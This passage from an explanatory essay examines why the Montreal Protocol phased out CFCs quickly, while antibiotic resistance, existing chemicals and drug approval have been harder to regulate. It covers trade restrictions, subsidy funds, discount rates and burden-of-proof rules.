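| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from 1989, 20% cut from 1993, 50% cut from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | 50% cut by 1995, 85% by 1997, full phase-out by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% cut by 1994, full phase-out by 1996 |

Such rapid tightening was possible because of a rule that few treaties have. Once the Protocol covers a chemical, a two-thirds majority of member countries can change the size and timing of the cuts. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, without ratification by their parliaments. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

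The parties base these decisions on expert reviews, which the treaty requires at least every four years. One panel assesses the atmosphere. Another, covering technology and economics, brings industry engineers and government experts together to judge which uses can switch and how soon. Reinstein also valued having chemical companies in the room during negotiations. When someone proposed in 1990 to control every form of trichloroethane, the industry people sitting behind him explained that one of the two forms had different uses and did not harm ozone. Companies could exaggerate the difficulty of switching, but competition helped to limit this because a firm with a substitute to sell had reason to contradict a rival that called the change impossible.

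Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled substances per person per year. Exceeding this limit would trigger the loss of the delay, and the country would then face the same cuts as industrialised countries. This arrangement gave poorer countries time to develop without allowing them to become large new users.

In 1990 the parties added a Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that UN agencies and the World Bank carry out the projects. The fund is still running. According to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, the parties agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years.

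The parties also allowed exemptions. Asthma inhalers could keep using CFCs until manufacturers had developed and tested replacements, and laboratories could keep small quantities. Chemical makers could use unlimited amounts of ozone-depleting substances as feedstock, the raw material for other chemicals, because the parties assumed the process would destroy nearly all of them.

### Did the threat to trade make countries join?

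Any country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol would have benefited from a repaired ozone layer at other countries' expense while selling cheaper refrigerators. The negotiators therefore restricted trade with non-parties. They banned trade in the chemicals, planned restrictions on products that contained them, and ordered a study of whether to restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics. The parties later decided that restricting this last group was impractical.

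The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions made the treaty self-enforcing, meaning that each country joined and stayed in out of self-interest. Suppose that giving up CFCs costs a country 20 more than it gains from its own cuts, that trade with each of 100 other countries is worth 1, and that members and outsiders don't trade with each other. If k of the others have joined, the country gets k − 20 by joining and 100 − k by staying out, so joining pays only when k is more than 60. The treaty unravels below that number, but above it every new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Once all have joined, a country that left would save 20 and lose 100.

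The difficulty is getting enough countries to join to pass the tipping point. The Protocol was to take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country risked being bound almost alone. The threat of trade restrictions also had to be believable. Such restrictions usually hurt the country that imposes them, but Barrett argued that members would want to impose these to stop their industries from losing business to outsiders. Reinstein's favourite example was the small refrigerator. CFC substitutes were more expensive and less efficient at first, so a Korean manufacturer still using CFCs could have taken over the American market.

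Reinstein also says that everybody joined in the end and the restrictions never had to be used. That fits Barrett's theory, since a threat that works does not have to be carried out, but the same thing would have happened if the threat had been unnecessary. The order in which countries joined provides a little evidence about whether the threat mattered. South Korea, the country the Americans were most worried about, did not come to Montreal but joined in 1992, with a large export industry at stake. China and India had refused to join without financial help, and joined only after the fund was created. The threat probably mattered most to exporters, and the money to large countries with growing home markets. Barrett regarded the two as complements.

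### Why it went faster than lead

The United States wanted a treaty partly because the expected benefits far exceeded the cost. The EPA estimated in the late 1980s that complying with the Protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits of some $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the estimated benefits were about $1.4 trillion. Those totals depend on valuing deaths far into the next century, but even if they were ten times too high, the United States would still have gained by cutting CFCs alone. It therefore had little incentive to free-ride on other countries' cuts.

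Skin cancer was also an easy danger to understand, and it mainly threatened light-skinned people, who made up most of the population in the countries that used most of the CFCs. According to Reinstein, industrialised countries accounted for 90% of consumption and almost all production in 1987. The voters in the countries that used CFCs were therefore largely the people likely to be harmed by them. Leaded gasoline, by contrast, did its worst damage to young children, and their parents could not see that damage.

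DuPont's interest in selling more expensive substitutes, another common explanation for the ban, looks more like a result of expected regulation than the original cause. DuPont had largely abandoned its research on substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely, and three weeks before its reversal in 1988 it was still arguing against a rapid phase-out. The company did have commercial reasons to support a ban. CFCs were a low-profit commodity that brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was ahead of its British rival ICI in developing replacements. Reinstein describes the talks between the United States and Europe as partly a trade contest between companies that had substitutes and companies that did not. Once DuPont's commercial interest existed, it made the phase-out much easier, as General Motors' catalytic converters had done for the switch to unleaded gasoline.

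In 1987 chemists knew which compounds to try as substitutes for CFCs, but no company would build factories for a more expensive product while CFCs remained legal. The announced cuts created a market for substitutes. Some users then discovered that they didn't need a substitute chemical. Electronics firms had washed circuit boards with CFCs for years, and several found ways to solder the boards that left no residue to wash off.

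Methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil, came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same fund and expert panels. Industrialised countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but American strawberry growers said that they had no adequate replacement and obtained exemptions for another decade. So good treaty design did not guarantee a fast phase-out where substitutes were poor and users were numerous and well organised. For CFCs, the small number of producers and the prospect of substitutes probably explain most of the speed in rich countries. The trade rules and the fund better explain why nearly every other country followed.

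### Substitutes, cheating and a loophole

The main replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not significantly deplete ozone, but they are strong greenhouse gases. Over a century, a kilogram of the HFC that car makers adopted for air conditioning warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide. This was still an improvement on CFC-12, which warms it around 10,000 times as much. But by 2016, HFC use was rising by 10–15% a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), as countries replaced older refrigerants and bought more air conditioners.

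That year the parties agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to bring HFCs under the Protocol, although it was a treaty about ozone. Industrialised countries are to cut them by 85% by 2036, and developing countries by 80–85% in the 2040s. The Secretariat expects this to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and 175 of the 198 parties have ratified the amendment. Replacing CFCs with HFCs had created another late harm, but the parties could use the institutions built for CFCs to deal with it.

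Cheating was harder to detect. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Journalists and an environmental group soon found Chinese foam manufacturers using the banned chemical because it was cheaper. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had dropped back. The system worked partly by luck, because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind of eastern China.

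The feedstock exemption leaves a legal source of emissions, because countries have to report feedstock use but do not have to limit it. The parties had assumed that feedstock use would decline and that only 0.5% of feedstock would escape into the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% escapes, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Together, these figures imply emissions about 19 times what the assumed leakage rate would give for the amount used in 2000. The researchers estimate that, at current rates, this could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073.

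### Recovery and the large hole of 2026

If countries keep to current policies, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. These dates come from the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The feedstock study's date of 2073 is presumably later because it tracks the remaining ozone-destroying chemicals. Ozone can recover sooner because rising carbon dioxide cools the upper stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. The full text of the next edition, WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026.

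The Antarctic ozone hole varies in size from year to year, so the large hole of 2026 does not necessarily contradict this forecast. It averaged 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, more than twice the area of the United States, and was the seventh-largest in 48 years of records, according to NOAA (2026). The 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades.

Such a swing can come from the weather but not from the chemicals, whose concentration changes by only about one percent a year. A hole needs both chlorine and very cold air. In August and September 2026, the waves of air that normally disturb the polar vortex were unusually weak, so the cold region was larger than usual. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the same weather with the chemical levels of 2000 would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles larger (about 2.5 to 5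 million square kilometres). The ozone loss inside the hole was also less severe than in the record years. Because weather affects the hole's size each year, the small hole of 2025 was weak evidence of recovery on its own. The steady decline of the chemicals and the hole's tendency in recent years to form later in the season are better evidence.

Separating the effects of weather on ozone from those of chemistry takes long, unbroken measurements, and these are at risk. In its September ozone bulletin, WMO (2026) called atmospheric monitoring essential to policy. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. There is also an unexplained gap between countries' reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amount scientists detect in the air. At their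 November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed building monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the global South, but they could not agree on how host countries would run them and adopted no decision.

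## Why has antibiotic resistance been harder to govern?

Antibiotic resistance is the ability of bacteria to survive a drug that once killed them or stopped their growth. Governments could aim to eliminate lead and CFCs because other products could eventually do the same jobs, but they can't do this with antibiotics. Surgery, chemotherapy and the care of premature babies depend on antibiotics, which would be worth having even if resistance were much worse. Governments therefore have to ration them, which means influencing millions of separate decisions about their use every year, indefinitely.

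### How each use adds to resistance

In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a mutation or gene that protects them from a drug. The drug kills their competitors, and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria also carry resistance genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that they can copy to nearby bacteria, including those of other species. A harmless gut bacterium can therefore pass resistance to a dangerous one.

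Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that doses too small to kill microbes could make them resistant. In one London hospital, the share of staphylococcal infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. Some experts were still optimistic. *Antimicrobial Resistance Determinants and Future Control*, a 2005 article, recalls a famous French microbiologist who predicted in 1952 that the bacteria behind gonorrhoea and much pneumonia would remain as sensitive to penicillin as ever. Resistance to a single drug often appeared within a few years, but chemists were finding new classes of antibiotic quickly enough for doctors to switch when one failed. Replacements did not run short until decades later.

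A course of antibiotics benefits the patient, but the harm from resistance is an externality spread over everyone who might later catch a resistant infection. Suppose each course does $20 of future harm across millions of people. A parent whose child has a cold may value a course at $5, just in case, although antibiotics do nothing against viruses. The same course is worth many thousands of dollars to someone with a bloodstream infection. A ban would prevent a net loss of $15 in the first case but lead to a death in the second. In theory, a $20 tax would deter only the parent, but it would also turn away some poor patients with serious infections. Health systems therefore rely mainly on prescriptions, guidelines and diagnostic tests.

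Similarly, a farmer who gives up antibiotics bears the whole loss from slower-growing animals but gets only a tiny share of the benefit from reduced resistance.

### Growth promoters and the proposal of 1977

In the late 1940s, researchers at the American company Lederle found that chicks grew faster on feed containing waste from making an antibiotic. Farmers were soon feeding small doses of antibiotics to healthy animals for months at a time, which gave resistant bacteria a lasting advantage across whole herds and flocks.

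After outbreaks of drug-resistant salmonella in calves, the British government asked a committee under the zoologist Michael Swann to investigate. The Swann report of 1969 recommended allowing growth promotion only with drugs that had little or no use in treating people or animals and would not make the drugs used for treatment less effective. Britain stopped the use of penicillin and tetracyclines for growth in 1971, but vets could still prescribe them. Regulators also paid too little attention to chemical similarities between farm drugs and medical ones. Avoparcin seemed acceptable as a growth promoter because doctors did not use it, but it closely resembles vancomycin, which became a crucial hospital drug. In Denmark in 1994, doctors used 24 kilograms of vancomycin, while farmers used 24,000 kilograms of avoparcin.

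In the United States in 1976, Stuart Levy and colleagues tested whether resistance could move from animals to people by giving chickens on one farm feed containing tetracycline. Within about a week, nearly all the chickens' gut bacteria were resistant. Over the following months, resistant bacteria also became much more common in the family living there than in their neighbours. The study showed that transfer was possible, but data from one farm were not enough to establish how much disease it caused.

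In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed withdrawing its approval for penicillin and most uses of tetracyclines in animal feed. The manufacturers were entitled to a hearing first. Congressional committees told the agency to wait for more research, and in 1980 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that the existing evidence neither proved nor disproved a danger to human health. The FDA never held the hearing. It formally dropped the proposal in 2011, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that it did not have to revive it.

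The demand for proof that resistance spread from farms to people was very hard to meet. A resistant infection in a hospital may descend from bacteria on a farm, but those bacteria could have passed through many people and swapped genes on the way. Nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how much resistance in human infections comes from livestock.

### What happened when Denmark stopped

Denmark banned avoparcin in 1995. Its farmers stopped using all antibiotic growth promoters in chickens and older pigs in 1998, and in young pigs by the end of 1999. Because the country tracked both drug use and resistance, researchers could measure the results:

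| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics used in livestock | 206 tonnes (1994) | 94 tonnes (2001) |
| Vancomycin resistance in *Enterococcus faecium* from chickens | 73% (1995) | 6% (2000) |
| Vancomycin resistance in *Enterococcus faecium* from pigs | About 20% (1997) | 6% (2000) |
| Feed needed per kilogram of chicken | 1.78 kg | 1.80 kg |

Danish chicken farmers' savings on drugs roughly covered the cost of the extra feed. Young pigs had more diarrhoea, and for several years vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat it. A panel convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) put the extra cost of raising a pig at about 1%. Danish pig production nevertheless grew from 18 million animals in 1992 to 27 million in 2008, while antibiotic use per kilogram of pork fell by half. Denmark had well-run farms and good veterinary services, so the change might cost more where hygiene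 is poor.

The European Union suspended avoparcin in 1997 and banned four more growth promoters in 1999. Pfizer challenged the ban on one of them, but a European court ruled in 2002 that the authorities did not have to wait for proof of harm. The EU ended the use of the last antibiotic growth promoters on 1 January 2006.

Banning antibiotics for one purpose did not always reduce total use. In the Netherlands, prescriptions for treating animals rose as use for growth promotion ended, largely cancelling out the reduction. Dutch use fell steeply only after the government set targets for total sales and began comparing farms and vets with their peers.

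### What American farmers may still do

In 2013 the FDA asked drug companies to stop labelling antibiotics for growth promotion in livestock if the drugs belonged to classes that doctors also use. The request was voluntary, but every affected company complied by January 2017. From then on, farmers also needed a vet's authorisation to give these drugs in feed or water.

Sales fell from 9.7 million kilograms in 2015 to about 5.6 million in 2017, partly because of the rule change and partly because food companies had responded to public opposition, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Sales of Antibiotics for Farm Animals Spiked in 2024*. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, put 2023 sales at 6.1 million kilograms in *FDA report shows small decline in sales of antibiotics for food-producing animals* (2024). The FDA reported that sales then rose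 by 16% in 2024, which implies about 7.1 million kilograms. That is 27% below the 2015 peak but more than a quarter above the 2017 level. The agency cautions that farmers do not necessarily use everything they buy, and a single year may not be a trend.

The 2017 change still permits "therapeutic use", which under American rules includes treating sick animals, controlling a disease that has appeared in a herd, and preventing disease before it appears. A vet can therefore authorise medicated feed for a whole barn of healthy pigs if a disease is likely. This may favour resistant bacteria about as much as using antibiotics for growth promotion, and some approvals have set no limit on how long the treatment can last. Since 2022 the EU has prohibited routine use and allowed preventive use only in exceptional cases, for an individual animal or a small number of animals.

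### Does resistance disappear when use stops?

The Danish results for avoparcin are among the best evidence that resistance can fall. Resistance often puts bacteria at a disadvantage, such as slower growth, so susceptible bacteria can become more common again once the drug is gone. But this disadvantage may be far smaller than the advantage resistant bacteria had while the drug was in use.

Suppose the ratio of resistant to susceptible bacteria grows by 9% a month while farmers use a drug and shrinks by 1% a month after they stop. Going from one resistant bacterium per thousand susceptible ones to equal numbers takes under seven years, and going back takes 57 years. If a further mutation removes the disadvantage that resistant bacteria have without the drug, as often happens in laboratory experiments, there is no reason to expect the ratio to fall.

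Resistance to one drug can also persist because farmers are using another. In Danish pigs, vancomycin resistance barely changed for two years after the avoparcin ban. Many of the bacteria carried the vancomycin resistance gene on the same plasmid as a gene for resistance to tylosin, another growth promoter, so using tylosin favoured both genes. Vancomycin resistance fell after farmers stopped using tylosin in 1998. In Norway, which also banned avoparcin in 1995, researchers still found resistant enterococci several years later on most of the poultry farms that had used it.

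The results in people are mixed too. In one German region, the share of healthy people carrying vancomycin-resistant enterococci fell from 12% in 1994 to 3% in 1997. The United States never approved avoparcin, but these bacteria still became a serious problem in American hospitals because the hospitals used a great deal of vancomycin. In Danish hospitals, infections rose in the 2010s, long after the farm ban, as resistant strains spread among patients.

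British doctors cut prescriptions of sulphonamides, an older class of antibiotic, by 97% during the 1990s, but resistance in *E. coli* from patients rose from 40% to 46%. In Finland, resistance to erythromycin in the bacteria that cause strep throat fell by almost half within a few years after doctors cut prescriptions. Cutting an antibiotic's use is therefore worth trying, but a government can't count on it to make the drug effective again.

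### How many people die of resistant infections?

*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (GBD 2021 Antimicrobial Resistance Collaborators, *The Lancet*, 2024) provides the most thorough estimates. It attributes 1.14 million deaths in 2021 to resistance and associates 4.71 million with it. Associated deaths include everyone who died with a resistant infection, while attributable deaths exclude those who would have died even if the infection had been susceptible to antibiotics. For example, if 40 patients have resistant infections and 15% die, all six deaths are associated with resistance. If susceptible infections would have killed 10% of the same patients, four would have died anyway, so only two deaths are attributable to resistance.

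The researchers first estimated how many deaths in each of 204 countries and territories involved infection. They divided these by type of infection and then by bacterium, estimated how often each bacterium resisted each drug, and applied the extra risk of death from resistance. Their 520 million records were very unevenly spread. Data on resistance before 2000 are sparse, and the model assumes that resistance to a given drug multiplies the risk of death by the same factor in every country. The estimate of around a million deaths a year from resistance is well supported, but the trend since 1990 depends much more on modelling.

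The forecast for 2050 is 1.91 million deaths attributable to antibiotic resistance (range 1.56 to 2.26 million) and 8.22 million deaths associated with it. Most of the increase comes from larger and older populations. The age-adjusted rate of attributable deaths falls from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 12.4 in 2050. The forecast leaves out the possible emergence of new resistant strains, so it could be too low.

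Better medicine has also hidden the growth of resistance from anyone looking only at the number of deaths. Between 1990 and 2019, rising resistance among the bacteria studied added about 675,000 to the annual number of deaths associated with resistance, and population growth and ageing added 2.5 million. Lower death rates from sepsis, the organ failure that severe infection can cause, reduced the annual total by 3.1 million, leaving it almost unchanged.

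A British government review in 2014 made an older and more famous forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. According to *Will 10 Million People Die a Year due to Antimicrobial Resistance* (de Kraker, Stewardson and Harbarth, 2016), the review seems to have assumed that infections would double and that resistance would quickly rise by 40 percentage points. The paper found no data to support either assumption. Some of the ratios used to extend the figures from bloodstream infections to other kinds came from two hospital studies, one with 12 relevant cases and the other with four. The *Lancet* forecast is a clear improvement, with published methods and ranges of uncertainty. It does not confirm the 10 million figure, which is five times its own forecast of attributable deaths, although the two forecasts cover different diseases.

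De Kraker and colleagues also argue that testing only some patients can overstate resistance, a criticism that applies to nearly all resistance data. For example, if 10 of a hospital's 100 infected patients have resistant bacteria, the hospital will find 10% resistance by testing everyone. If it tests only the 20 patients who failed to recover on the first drug, eight of whom have resistant bacteria, it will find 40%.

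The most widely quoted surveillance figure is that one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant. It comes from WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on more than 23 million confirmed cases. From 2018 to 2023, resistance rose in over 40% of the combinations of bacterium and drug that WHO tracked. But according to *Top 10 Public Health Challenges in 2025*, 48% of countries reported nothing for 2023, and about half of those that did report lacked the systems to produce reliable data. WHO was still using the one-in-six figure in November 2026.

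### Paying for drugs that stay on the shelf

New antibiotics could make up for some of the lost effectiveness, but doctors rightly save them for infections that older drugs can't treat. The better hospitals are at saving a drug, the less of it they buy and the less its maker earns. Patients also take antibiotics for days or weeks, while they may take drugs for high blood pressure for life. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

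In September 2026 Merck withdrew Recarbrio, an antibiotic for resistant infections, from the American market. CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market* quotes the head of an antibiotic investment fund, who fears that if large companies can't sustain such drugs, smaller ones have little chance. Brad Spellberg, a hospital medical chief, replied that Recarbrio was barely different from its competitors and "was never going to be used". Both may be right. Sales are a bad measure of a reserve antibiotic's value, but low sales don't prove that a drug is valuable, so any scheme that pays companies on a basis other than sales has to judge the quality of the drug directly.

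In 2022, Britain's National Health Service agreed to pay up to £10 million a year for each of two antibiotics, however much of them its hospitals used, so the companies would gain nothing by encouraging extra use. It based the payments on an assessment of the drugs' value to the health service. Britain later opened the scheme to more drugs, with payments of £5 million to £20 million a year. But Britain is a small part of the world market, and its payments alone cannot support the development of a new drug.

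The American version is the PASTEUR Act, summarized by the Office of Senator Michael Bennet in *The PASTEUR Act (S.4875)* (2026). The government would pay $75 million to $300 million a year per drug for up to ten years, minus what the company earned from sales. A company with a $100 million annual contract and $20 million in sales would receive $80 million. Another $10 million in sales would reduce the payment by $10 million, so selling more would not increase the company's revenue. Since this also weakens the reason to serve customers well, the contract would require reliable supply and plans for careful use. The bill's $6 billion would cover two ten-year contracts at $300 million a year, or eight at $75 million, before subtracting sales.

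Members of Congress first introduced the PASTEUR Act in 2020. By February 2026 it had never reached a floor vote, according to CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. New versions went to committee in the House that month and in the Senate in June. Congress had still not passed the bill in August, when CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* appeared. The current bills will lapse unless they pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

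The EU has moved further, adopting a pharmaceutical reform on 25 November 2026 that lets member states join a voluntary subscription scheme (German Center for Infection Research, *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted*, 2026). The reform also created a voucher that gives the maker of a priority antibiotic longer market exclusivity for another medicine. The voucher needs no new government budget, but health systems pay for it indirectly because cheaper copies of the other medicine arrive later.

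### The UN declaration of 2024

In September 2024, governments at the United Nations promised to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10% from the 2019 level by 2030. Unlike the Montreal Protocol, the declaration has no binding limits or trade restrictions. An early draft called for a 30% cut in antibiotic use in farming, but the final text only commits governments to strive for a meaningful reduction. A binding limit would be harder to design than one for CFCs because many poor countries need more antibiotics for people who now go without. The GBD collaborators estimate that better treatment of infections and wider access to antibiotics could avert 92 million deaths from 2025 to 2050. They estimate that new drugs for an especially difficult group of bacteria could avert 11 million. The 92 million figure includes deaths unrelated to resistance and assumes broad improvements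 in health care.

Two years after the declaration, action lagged far behind its commitments, according to *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026). *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (WHO, 2026) reports that 173 countries have developed national plans, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say they have the necessary funding and have fully implemented their plans. Just over half of countries have systems for monitoring antibiotic use and resistance, which means many governments would struggle to tell whether their rationing was working.

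## Do late harms make regulators act too late?

Regulators often act too late against slow damage from products already in use. But agencies that must approve products before they are sold may make the opposite mistake and keep useful ones off the market for years. Which mistake regulators make depends largely on which losses the public can see and trace to an official's decision, and late harms are among the hardest to trace.

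### Why thin evidence favours a product in use

When a product is new, its maker can measure how it benefits customers but can only guess at any late harm. Analysts tend to leave out harms they cannot estimate, which in effect values them at zero. When the EPA tightened the limits on lead in petrol in 1985, for example, it counted refiners' costs in full but did not rely on the much larger benefits from lower blood pressure. The rule passed anyway, but one with a less favourable balance might not have.

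Safety studies also tend to end before a late harm can appear. Suppose a product gives cancer to one user in a hundred, but never within fifteen years. A two-year trial will find no cases, even with a million subjects. If ten million people use the product, 100,000 of them will eventually get cancer. By the time researchers can study long use, the product may have changed. Hansen and Tickner note that most research on mobile phones concerned analogue models, which digital ones had already replaced, and that nobody had completed a study of children. Laboratories partly avoid the long wait by testing chemicals on rats, which live only two or three years, but a chemical that harms rats may not harm people.

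While the evidence is thin, the outcome depends on who has to prove what. Suppose a product is worth 100 to its users and has a 40% chance of causing damage worth 500. The expected damage is 200, so a ban makes sense, but a regulator who has to show that damage is more likely than not can't impose one. If the maker instead has to show a 95% chance that its product is safe, an equally useful product with a 6% chance of causing the same damage stays off the market, although its expected damage is only 30. Either rule can lead to wrong decisions, and when the harm is late, those decisions can stand for decades. In 1925, the critics of leaded gasoline had to prove that it was harmful, and it was half a century before anyone could.

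Officials rarely stay in office long enough to see late harms appear. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General who called the 1925 conference on leaded gasoline, retired in 1936, more than forty years before Needleman published his study of lead in children's teeth. An official who restricts a product hears from its makers within weeks, but never from the people the restriction will protect. It is hard to tell how much these weak incentives delay regulation, because the evidence of harm is usually weak at the same time.

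### The 62,000 chemicals already on sale

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA before making a new chemical. It left about 62,000 existing chemicals on the market without review. The agency could order a company to test one of them, but usually only after finding that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which was hard to do without test results. In the act's first forty years, the EPA ordered tests on a few hundred existing chemicals and restricted five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

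In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned nearly all products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, although the judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous. The Toxic Substances Control Act required the least burdensome measure that would give adequate protection, and the court held that the EPA had not shown why milder measures would fail. The EPA did not ban the last type of asbestos in American use until 2024.

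Exempting existing products is defensible, because no agency could have reviewed 62,000 chemicals at once and factories had invested in them lawfully. But the exemption also protects hazardous older chemicals from competition, because a safer substitute has to go through a review that they avoided. Congress amended the act in 2016 to require evaluations of existing chemicals, with at least 20 high-priority evaluations under way at a time and about three years for each. At that minimum pace, reviewing all 62,000 would take about 9,300 years, although companies no longer make many of them and most probably don't need a full evaluation.

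American drug law treated old products differently. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked, and it applied the requirement to drugs approved since 1938 as well. Reviewing the older drugs took two decades, but by 1984 the FDA had reached decisions on nearly 3,300 products and found about 1,050 of them ineffective.

### How the official discount rate settles cases

Even when a regulator can estimate a late harm, the discount rate may decide whether preventing it looks worthwhile. American agencies take their rates from Circular A-4, the guidance on cost-benefit analysis from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, the economist Cordes (2026) writes that the official rate was originally 10% and was lowered to 7% in 1992. In the circular's first version, issued in 2003, OMB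 told agencies to calculate results at both 7% and 3%.

The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) used the example of a vaccine that prevents cancer in women. Averaged over everyone who receives it, the vaccine brings a benefit of about $4,500 at the time when the benefit arrives. If that is forty years after the injection, the official rates give these present values:

| Guidance | Rate | Present value of the benefit |
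|---|---|---|
| Before 1992 | 10% | $100 |
| From 1992 | 7% | $300 |
| 2003 version of Circular A-4 | 7% and 3% | $300 and $1,380 |
| 2023 version | 2% | $2,040 |
| Since February 2025 | 7% and 3% | $300 and $1,380 |

A course of injections costing $500 would fail at a 7% discount rate and pass easily at 2%. It would both fail and pass under the 2003 guidance, so the agency's leaders could emphasise whichever result they prefer.

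The 2023 version dropped the 7% rate. Its default rate was 2% for effects up to 2079, falling gradually to 1.1% for the most distant ones, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 but to most final rules only from January 2025. That same month, the White House's executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) required OMB to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version. OMB did so on 12 February, less than a year after the new version first applied. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to Circular A-4 by July 2026, so 7% and 3% are again in force. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports that the EPA changed the instructions for its air-pollution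 calculator to match.

The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) explained that the 7% discount rate was based on the return to private capital, so it suits rules that displace investment, while the 3% rate was based on how ordinary savers discount future consumption. The case for 7% is that a million dollars spent on pollution filters could instead have been invested at that rate and grown to $29 million in fifty years, more than enough to compensate the people harmed, although in practice nobody sets that money aside for them.

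Britain derives its rate from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

r = ρ + ηg

Here ρ is the rate at which people prefer the present simply because it is sooner, g is the growth of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With Cordes's figures for Britain, 1.5% + 1.0 × 2.0% gives 3.5%. Cordes, who reviewed the American revision for OMB, thought a default rate below 3% was hard to defend because central banks had held interest rates down during the years OMB used to calculate it. He suggested 3%, with 2% and 4–5% as alternatives.

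The argument for a discount rate that falls over time rests on uncertainty about the right rate. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the expected present value of $100 a century from now is the average of $37 and $0.12, or about $18.50. A single rate of 1.7% gives the same value, whereas over ten years the equivalent rate is 3.5%. The equivalent rate falls toward 1% at longer horizons because the 7% case contributes almost nothing to the average.

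For many rules, the choice of discount rate makes no difference. The 1985 limits on lead in gasoline would have passed a cost-benefit test whichever rate the EPA used, because motorists began saving on repairs at once. Some laws also forbid regulators to consider costs, as the Clean Air Act does when the EPA sets national air-quality standards. The rate matters most for rules whose only large benefit comes decades after the costs.

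### The 1962 drug law and the deaths nobody counts

Drug regulators have more reason to be slow than hasty. People harmed by a dangerous drug they approved can be identified and can testify before Congress, while those who die because a good drug was delayed appear to have died of their disease. In a 1974 speech to the National Press Club, FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt said that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count.

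Before 1962, an American company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. Then thalidomide, a sedative sold mainly in Europe, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Congress responded with a law that made companies wait for the FDA's approval and prove that their drugs worked. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old law, which covered safety.

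In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman studied the effects of the 1962 law. New chemical entities, drugs containing a single substance not sold before, had averaged 42 a year from 1951 to 1962 and only 16 from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the earlier years to predict how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and valued the missing ones by what patients had been willing to pay for new drugs in the past. To see whether the law had kept out ineffective drugs, he compared how well sales of new drugs held up before and after it as doctors gained experience with them. He found little difference and concluded that the market had already been weeding out ineffective drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic profile, reports that he concluded the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and imposed a net cost of $300–400 million a year in preventable sickness and death.

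Critics have good replies to parts of this argument. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962. Research also became less productive in Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked, though the fall there was smaller. A simple count gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough, and the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. A Cato Institute article that starts in 1955 gives a steeper fall, from 50 new drugs a year to 17. It also says that developing a drug in 1976 cost 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. If the law only doubled the cost, as Peltzman found, most of that increase had other causes or came later.

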